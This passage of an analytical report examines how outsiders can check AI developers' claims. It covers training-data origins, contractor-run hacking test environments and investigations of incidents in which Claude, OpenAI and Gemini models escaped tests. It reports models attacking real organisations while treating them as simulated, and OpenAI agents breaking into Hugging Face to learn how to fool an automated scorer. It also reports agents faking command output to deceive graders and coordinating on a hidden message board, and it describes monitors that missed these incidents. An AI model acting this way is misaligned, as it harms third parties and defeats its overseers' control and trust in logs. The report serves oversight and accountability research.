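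These error rates do not apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses most of the data behind a leading model. Ilić and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, but pretraining has no such earlier version. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes further difficulties. One text leaves a faint signal among trillions of words, and it is hard to find unseen texts similar enough for a fair comparison. Near-copies also make it harder to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. A model may know a novel's best passages from reviews that quote them, or may have trained on a paraphrase that no longer matches the original.

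Tests of this kind also need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which developers of commercial models often withhold. Without them, an outsider can try to make the model recite a text. But as Shen and colleagues note, a model can memorise a text without ever reciting it, and recent research has got models to produce, word for word, passages they had not trained on.

Even a perfect test could show only whether a text was in the training data, so it could not have shown whether a model learned *The Lost Night* from a pirated copy or one Anthropic had bought.

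### What a lawsuit brought out

The distinction came to light because Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. The court's orders draw on internal messages, download records and testimony:

- In early 2021 a co-founder of Anthropic downloaded Books3, knowing that its 196,640 books were pirated.
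- The company took at least five million more books from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022.
- It later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books for legal reasons, but kept the files.
- From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut up and scanned.

In June 2025 the judge ruled that fair use, a legal exception to copyright, covered training on the books and scanning the purchased ones, but not building a permanent library from pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

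These records are stronger evidence than a public summary because most of them date from before the lawsuit, when Anthropic's staff were writing for each other. The catalogues are one example. Anthropic argued that identifying the books it had downloaded would be a nightmare, but both sides had already used ISBNs and hashes to identify the authors' books. In July 2025 the judge allowed a class action covering books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent.

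In a lawsuit brought by authors, even the court had trouble finding out which books Anthropic had used to train which models. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the data mix for several models, then took it back in April 2025. It also told the authors that it could not count all the copies it had made for training. The judge noted that Anthropic knew more than it had put before the court and resolved the gaps against the company. An ordinary customer can't impose that consequence when a developer's disclosure is incomplete.

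Discovery is also slow and narrow. Four years passed between the first downloads and the ruling, and the court examined only what was relevant to the dispute over books. Discovery could also lead developers to keep fewer such catalogues once they see how useful these are to plaintiffs. A legal duty to preserve records of origin would reduce that temptation.

An auditor with access to the data could check its origins without waiting for a lawsuit. She could draw 300 texts at random from the final training set and ask for the contract, crawl log or consent form behind each. If all 300 had one, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of texts in the whole set lacked one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She could then contact some of the rights holders and workers to check that the documents were true. If the developer had discarded the record numbers when it merged its datasets, she would discover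 this within the first few texts.

### What screening can attest

The claim that dangerous or abusive material is gone needs a different check, because it depends on what the filter missed. Suppose 1,000 of a billion scraped images are abusive. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves ten. The contractor that ran the filter can't count the missed images from its record of what was removed. To estimate the miss rate, it has to test the filter on examples that people have already labelled, and these may be easier to recognise than the ones in the data.

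Developers also screen data to avoid teaching a model bad behaviour. Even a perfect record of this screening would not show that the data is safe. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which had passed a safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned. This was a deliberate stress test, so it does not show how often ordinary screened data has this effect, or whether a much larger model would be affected.

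A supplier that describes its data as "screened" can attest to which filter it ran, which files it screened, and how well the filter did on known examples. The developer still has to test the model's behaviour after training, because the supplier cannot vouch for how a model trained on those files will behave.

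## Test environments run by contractors

To test how well a model can hack, developers let it attack practice targets, usually in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. They hire contractors for some of this testing. In 2026 Anthropic and three of its rivals learned that their models had reached the internet from environments run by the same contractor and had broken into real organisations' systems.

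The contractor was Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up. Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that it has about 45 staff and about $80 million in venture funding. Its tests include "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The safety of everyone outside the environment therefore depended mainly on the claim "this test environment has no internet access" being true.

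### What each company assumed

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until late July. It does not say which company was supposed to close the connection. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an unnamed source gave a somewhat different account, saying that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. OpenAI (2026), whose models encountered the same fault, describes the tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet".

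These accounts would be consistent if the environment could run with or without an internet connection and each company thought the other knew which setting was in use. Anthropic evidently assumed the environment was isolated, because it told Claude in the prompt that this was a simulation without internet access. Claude was thus the last party in the attestation chain to rely on that claim, and when it encountered real systems, it usually treated them as part of the exercise. The prompt also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

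Anthropic at first thought the false prompt largely explained Claude's behaviour, but later revised this view. In September it published a closer study of the incidents, mainly one involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence it had encountered, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The false prompt was still a mistake, but a model that weighed the evidence fairly might have stopped.

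### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and four of those six had attacked the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the absence of complaints had been no evidence that the environment was sealed.

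In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and a much larger search.

| | July search | September search |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Selection | Cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | A deliberately wide range, including other tests and training environments |
| Method | Search by an AI agent | Automated scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
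| Incidents found | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |

Anthropic's July statement that it had "identified three incidents" was accurate. But readers could conclude that there were no others only if Anthropic's list included every run with internet access and its search caught every incident on the list. The list was incomplete. Anthropic had selected runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, although mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the problem. In August, while assembling records for METR, an outside organization that has agreed to investigate the incidents, Anthropic discovered transcripts that its internal review had missed.

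The September search is much better evidence because it did not depend on knowing which environments were connected. It found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. But finding four known cases is a weak test. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as 53%. The four are also not a fair sample, since Anthropic knew about them when it ran the search. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by planting altered transcripts among the real ones and counting how many the search finds.

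Using Claude as the reviewer adds another weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too relied on the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. The scan for web addresses avoids this problem because it searches for traces of a connection regardless of what the model wrote about them. Anthropic's transcripts probably contain few undiscovered serious incidents, but "at least four" is still the safest count.

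### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the name of a fictional company matched a real web domain. It also argues that the disclosures by Irregular's customers concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and it describes a name clash in only one. The incidents could still share a misconfiguration, but Irregular's description does not cover them all.

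Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also points out that Irregular offers several explanations for the clash of names. It says its background check missed an obscure domain, but also warns that new domains can appear after a test is designed. One of its proposed remedies, rechecking names before each run, would directly address only the second problem. Woodward said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular gave no dates for its fixes and no criteria for judging them.

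The post also gave no total number of incidents. Earlier that month, an Irregular spokesperson had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The fault had also affected Google, which confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew Google was affected when it declined to answer.

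Irregular's August post says it waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", though it later refers only to "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality. Google had decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anyone who counted the public disclosures in August would have missed one developer and three affected companies.

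The two companies also differ over responsibility. Anthropic says that safeguards on either side could have prevented the incidents, and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Since the end of August it has also blamed its models' recklessness. Irregular admits errors in its setup but emphasises how hard they were to notice. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular doubts that the case it examined reveals anything notable about a particular model's behaviour.

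US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned Meta, Irregular's client, about a similar incident. In a letter published by her office (2026), she called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked whether Meta was confident it had found the full extent of the access. Questioning the developer makes sense because it decides whether to remove a model's safeguards and can withhold the model until someone has tested the environment.

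### Trying the connection

A simple test would have made most of these assurances unnecessary. Before each run, a script on every machine in the environment could try to contact several outside addresses by every available route, and the run would not start if any of them answered. Checking only the machine where Claude started might not have been enough, because some of the open connections were on machines it reached during the exercise. The test would take minutes, a small delay even on a 48-hour schedule.

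Anthropic could have tested for internet access without inspecting Irregular's machines. Its model was already running commands on them, so Anthropic could have asked the model to try to load a harmless web page and report the result. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A successful connection disproves the claim of isolation, but the claim may still be false if the connection fails. The script may overlook a route, someone may change the settings afterwards, or a model may exploit an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's models did before reaching Hugging Face. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude used connections that were already open, so a thorough test would probably have prevented them.

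Continuous network logs would cover what happens after the test. A firewall outside the environment could record every attempted connection in a log the model cannot alter. Irregular says monitoring is difficult because its tests are full of attacks, which ordinary security tools flag whether or not they are legitimate. This is a problem when a test needs internet access. In a sealed environment, any traffic to an outside address other than the developer's own model service is a fault, so a monitor doesn't have to judge whether an attack is legitimate.

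Security monitoring helped the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, contain an incident of its own in July. The institute had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them took unauthorised actions against real people and services. According to OpenAI, monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The fault at Irregular went unnoticed for about six months after the earliest known incident.

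It is unclear what network logs exist from Anthropic's tests. Members of Congress asked the company on 10 August whether anyone had collected them and who was responsible for reviewing them. A follow-up letter published by Representative Casar's office repeats the question because Anthropic's reply had not addressed it. Investigators could use complete logs to check the transcript search, since the logs would record outward connections regardless of what Claude wrote about them. Logs would not normally show the contents of encrypted traffic, so investigators would still need the transcripts to understand what the model did.

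### Supplier and independent evaluator

Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone and "provide independent, third-party assessments of our models". Developers and their customers may use such assessments as evidence that a model is safe to release. Irregular, for example, tested two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and concluded that they "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

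Irregular is better placed than a developer to report unwelcome findings about a model, although the developer is its customer. But it isn't independent when it judges whether its own test environment worked. For much the same reason, US rules bar a company's auditor from keeping the accounts it audits. In OpenAI's case, Irregular helped run the test, reported the fault and investigated the damage, and OpenAI based part of its public account on that investigation.

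A faulty environment can also distort test results. A model that spends hours attacking a real company instead of the practice target may score too low, while one that finds help online may score higher than it would offline. The few runs that led to known incidents would hardly change an average score, but other runs may have used the internet connection without harming anyone. Anyone who relies on the score therefore needs evidence about the environment as well as the model.

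Developers have good reason to let the firm that builds a test also run it, because that firm knows the exercises best and few firms can do this work. But several developers hired the same firm, Irregular, so a single fault made their claims false together, which is known as a common-cause failure. Developers could keep using Irregular's exercises and ask a different party to test whether the environment is isolated and recheck a sample of the scores. Checking the isolation is mechanical, so the second party would not need Irregular's skill in designing attacks.

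### What Anthropic has changed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company concedes that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new practices. Partners that test such models with reduced safeguards are now expected to:

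- run tests without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved, since models often look elsewhere when it can't;
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet");
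- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Where a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access entirely until it has a new containment process, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's promised white paper on safe testing had no publication date as of early November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

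Better prompts are probably the weakest of these protections. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. The tests before each run and the live monitoring should be more effective if partners carry them out. Anthropic says it has asked partners to commit to these practices, but the practices it describes do not include sending it the results. If a partner only confirms that it has checked the configuration, Anthropic will again be relying on an attestation. Anthropic could instead ask for the output of the connection test and the firewall log from each run, which the partner could easily provide.

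## Incident investigations by law firms, forensic firms and outside researchers

Logs from a test environment can show that a model escaped. The developer then has to account for everything that followed, and it often gives the public a single claim, such as "we have contained the incident". That claim has at least five parts, and checking each one would require different records.

| Part of the claim | Records that could settle it | Who holds them |
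|---|---|---|
| When the company detected the incident | Alerts, on-call notes and staff messages, with their original times | Developer |
| How far it reached | Logs from the affected systems, compared with the model's own transcripts | Victims and developer |
| Whom the company told, and when | Emails and notices | Senders and recipients |
| What caused it | Prompts, settings and transcripts; for a model's behaviour, also its training records and the model itself | Developer |
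| Whether the company has fixed it | Results of repeating the attack on the changed system | Nobody, until someone runs the test |

Outsiders can check much of the second and third parts without the developer's help, because victims have their own logs and recipients have their own copies of notices. For the rest, outsiders depend on the investigators to whom the developer gives access, and the first of these is often a law firm.

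### How lawyers come to run the investigation

Management usually hires the law firm, but a committee of the board may do so if management's conduct is in question. The law firm then hires a forensic firm, whose engineers copy disks, read logs and reconstruct what happened. The engineers report to the lawyers, which helps the company argue that the engineers' work is legally privileged.

In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts. A plaintiff can demand the log of an alert and ask an engineer under oath when the alert arrived, even if the engineer has already told the company's lawyer. A company can lose privilege by sharing a protected communication with outsiders, which gives it a reason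 to publish as little of the lawyers' work as possible.

A dispute over a forensic report at Capital One, a US bank, showed the limits of the second protection. In July 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 106 million people. It already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant to help with such incidents. The bank, its law firm and Mandiant then signed a new agreement for the same services, except that Mandiant would work under the lawyers' direction and report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

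In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The main question was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and the judges concluded that it would have. The bank had booked Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense rather than a legal one, and it had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

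The ruling also showed other companies how to keep their next report secret, by writing a separate contract for the lawyers' investigation, paying for it from the legal budget and sharing the result with very few people. The retailer Target had succeeded in keeping a report secret in 2015 partly because it ran two investigations side by side, one for its lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes. But a report that few employees may read is of little use to the engineers who have to repair the system.

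### What investigators leave unwritten

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. It found that lawyers often restricted contact between the forensic firm and the client's staff, and told investigators to leave out recommendations for better security. Some lawyers wanted no written report, so investigators gave their findings orally. Insurers, who could have learned from many breaches which defences fail, often received very little information.

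The interviews give a relying party good reason not to be reassured by a missing finding, because the investigators may have made it and never written it down. They cannot establish how common each practice is, or whether companies that followed it had more breaches later.

Defenders of privilege reply that it encourages candour. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which protected employees' statements to company lawyers who were investigating suspected bribes. An engineer who dismissed an alert may admit it to a lawyer, but would hesitate if a plaintiff might later read the admission. Without that admission, the company might never learn why nobody acted on the alert.

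This is a good argument for protecting interviews, but the privilege protects the engineer less than the argument suggests, because it belongs to the company, which can later give the interview notes to prosecutors. The argument is much weaker for the technical findings that Schwarcz and colleagues were mainly concerned with, since the contents of a server log don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak frankly. And candour inside the company helps outsiders only if the company acts on what it learns or passes it on.

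### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI

The best-known law-firm review at an AI company shows how little the public may learn from one. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days under an agreement that replaced most of the directors. In December a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired WilmerHale to investigate the events behind the dismissal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

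In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal. The law firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full findings or the evidence behind them.

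Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor, by then the board's chairman, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Both statements could be true, since the directors may have lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety, without believing that any product was unsafe. WilmerHale presumably knew whether this was the case, but readers can't tell from the summary.

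The investigation's mandate was to explain a board decision, so the summary is poor evidence that OpenAI's safety practices were either good or bad. It is better evidence that someone with access to the documents looked for grounds that required Altman's removal and found none. But relying on it even for that means trusting a committee whose members had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

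### When OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face

Lawyers also helped respond to the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI credits "outside counsel", without naming the firm, and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. This time, however, OpenAI also published its own detailed account and let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

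Its report contains several dates on which the company could be said to have detected the problem:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
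- On 5 July a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to that server. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.
- From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
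- On 19 July a third alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it discovered its role in the attack on 20 July and disclosed it a day later, although its staff had known about the message board for more than three weeks. The choice of discovery date will matter more from January, when New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents takes effect.

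The early dates are credible because they embarrass OpenAI, which published them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. This explanation is harder to check, because an outsider would need the staff's messages and interviews to find out who told whom.

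### What each investigation added

| Investigator | Evidence | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the victim | Its own systems' records | How far the attackers got, step by step |
| OpenAI | Alerts, transcripts, training records and staff | The earlier warnings, the disclosures and the repairs |
| CrowdStrike | OpenAI's findings and presumably its records | Validation of "key findings", according to OpenAI |
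| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Why the agents attacked and how they worked together |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to TechSpot. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's report notably more technical than OpenAI's. It included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, but a hacked company may prefer to describe the intruder as formidable.

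Its records also confirmed the link between the two companies' investigations. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. Because the two companies had different interests and reached the same conclusion from separate records, it is very unlikely that either misidentified the attacker.

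CrowdStrike's contribution is the hardest to weigh because "key findings" could mean the dates of the alerts, the claim that no customer data was affected, or only the technical route of the attack. A reader who does not know which findings CrowdStrike examined should not be much more confident in any particular one because of its involvement.

A lawsuit could reveal more of CrowdStrike's work. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, seeking an injunction against unauthorised access to other companies' systems. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. If a court applied the Capital One test, OpenAI could point out that CrowdStrike was assisting its lawyers. The plaintiffs could reply that, by OpenAI's account, CrowdStrike also helped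 to improve its "technology, policies, and procedures", which a company would want after any serious breach.

### Disagreements between OpenAI and METR

The outside researchers were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its report the same day, and the two accounts of the cause don't quite match.

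OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, because they thought it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The scorer made no such check. Hiding the answers better would help against the behaviour OpenAI describes, but would do little about agents that want to disguise how they got the answers.

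OpenAI and METR agree that unsolvable tasks contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. METR also reports that the instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another route. Forlini notes that these instructions are missing from OpenAI's report.

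OpenAI and METR also disagree about the reliability of the evidence. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which agents had faked part of what a command appeared to do. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a stored log afterwards, and METR found no case of that either. But an unedited log is still misleading if the output it recorded was faked.

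All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases it saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people. Common Dreams missed this distinction when it reported that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

### How far METR could check its evidence

Almost everything METR analysed came from OpenAI. On their first two visits, METR's researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR doubted that the set was complete, OpenAI supplied a larger one, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

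METR then tested whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If agents missing from the set had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have included at least one of theirs with 99.4% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. The method could not reveal messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought deletion unlikely, but agents had gained administrator access to the underlying machines by the day before the copy.

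The researchers could read only a small part of this material themselves, because a single transcript could run to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. When one agent summarised an episode in which an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view, and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

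Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, the investigation would score at most 1 out of 3, because the checker shared technology with the agents it was checking and OpenAI controlled the logs. The weakness is real, though the score seems harsh on researchers who spot-checked the results and disclosed the problem. Another developer's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's own machines, could have reread a sample of the transcripts without exposing them to a competitor.

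### The terms of the investigation

METR's agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, limited the investigation to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI added the seventh question, on whether the test itself had contributed, and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore examined only one of the five parts of the incident claim in any depth, the cause, and it could not investigate the origin of the behaviour in training.

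OpenAI said it chose the first date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software server, and the last because that was when the attack on Hugging Face ended, which Hugging Face's records and METR's transcripts support. But these dates leave out the warning in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

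Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee investigating the incident, has complained that the researchers had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath", CyberScoop reports. He also accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

The complaint about the weeks METR could not examine is stronger than the complaint about redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version. It also removed some context about how the main model had been trained. But METR could disclose the terms, marked or described the important redactions, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to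 its conclusions. Readers can therefore allow for the redactions, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what METR would have found in the weeks it was not allowed to examine.

In OpenAI's defence, it brought the researchers in eight days after disclosing the incident, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The original plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, gave them more data each time and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. METR revised its findings substantially after both return visits, so the public has a more accurate report than it would have had under the original plan. METR considers the exercise an "excellent precedent".

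METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. An unpaid investigator who depends on a developer for access faces a milder form of the pressure on Gujarat's pollution auditors, who had to please plant operators to keep their fees.

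### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

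Preparing records for METR had already led Anthropic to the fourth incident, so expecting an outside reader can make a company search its own files more carefully.

Anthropic announced the agreement in September, so eight weeks of work starting then would have ended by late November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, but it also omitted METR's August report on OpenAI, so this is only weak evidence that the investigation is unfinished. When a report appears, its value will depend partly on what Anthropic lets METR publish. In a separate METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

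### The case for a public investigator

On 28 July, a day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR described how it thought incidents should be investigated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wanted outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR could do neither. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

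Such access is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it. A public investigator with subpoena power could demand the records, choose which period to examine and publish without the developer's approval. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It can compel evidence, but it issues recommendations instead of fines, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its rules also bar lawyers for the parties and their insurers from the investigating team. These limits protect candour while allowing the findings to be published, which legal privilege cannot do.

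Computer security has had a similar body without subpoena power, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US federal panel of officials and private experts. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email, and Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. The board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had later realised the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it only after months and repeated questions from the board. The board was therefore able to expose a false statement about the cause of an incident even though it relied on cooperation. But it was not independent of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed its members in January 2025.

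Congress can issue its own subpoenas, and Toh argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the government must examine the systemic failures with a view to regulation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley sent Altman 16 questions due 1 October and asked for internal communications. These could show who knew about the message board in June, a question METR was not allowed to investigate. Liu, citing Hawley, reports that Altman declined an invitation to the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. METR's president did appear, and in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have actually observed from AI systems. A committee can compel companies to hand over documents, but its members also have elections and legislation to think about and are not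 trained to read transcripts.

A permanent investigator would also struggle to hire people who understand these models, because developers pay them far more than governments do. It would hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. If answers were compulsory, companies might have their lawyers answer every question, whereas OpenAI's researchers appear to have talked freely to METR. The investigator could keep much of that cooperation by asking first and using subpoenas only when a company refused or narrowed the investigation's scope.

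Current bills in Congress would provide some of what such a body needs. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a House bill that would require independent security audits by government-accredited auditors. The body could recruit trained investigators from among these auditors, although an audit checks a company's controls and does not by itself explain a particular failure. According to DW, the separate AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records.

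The duty to preserve records may be the more urgent of these. METR's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times. Automatic resets of the agents' machines had also erased parts of the record. A preservation rule for AI incidents would have to cover timestamps and a working copy of the model, as well as what the agents wrote.

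## Assessors with access inside the company

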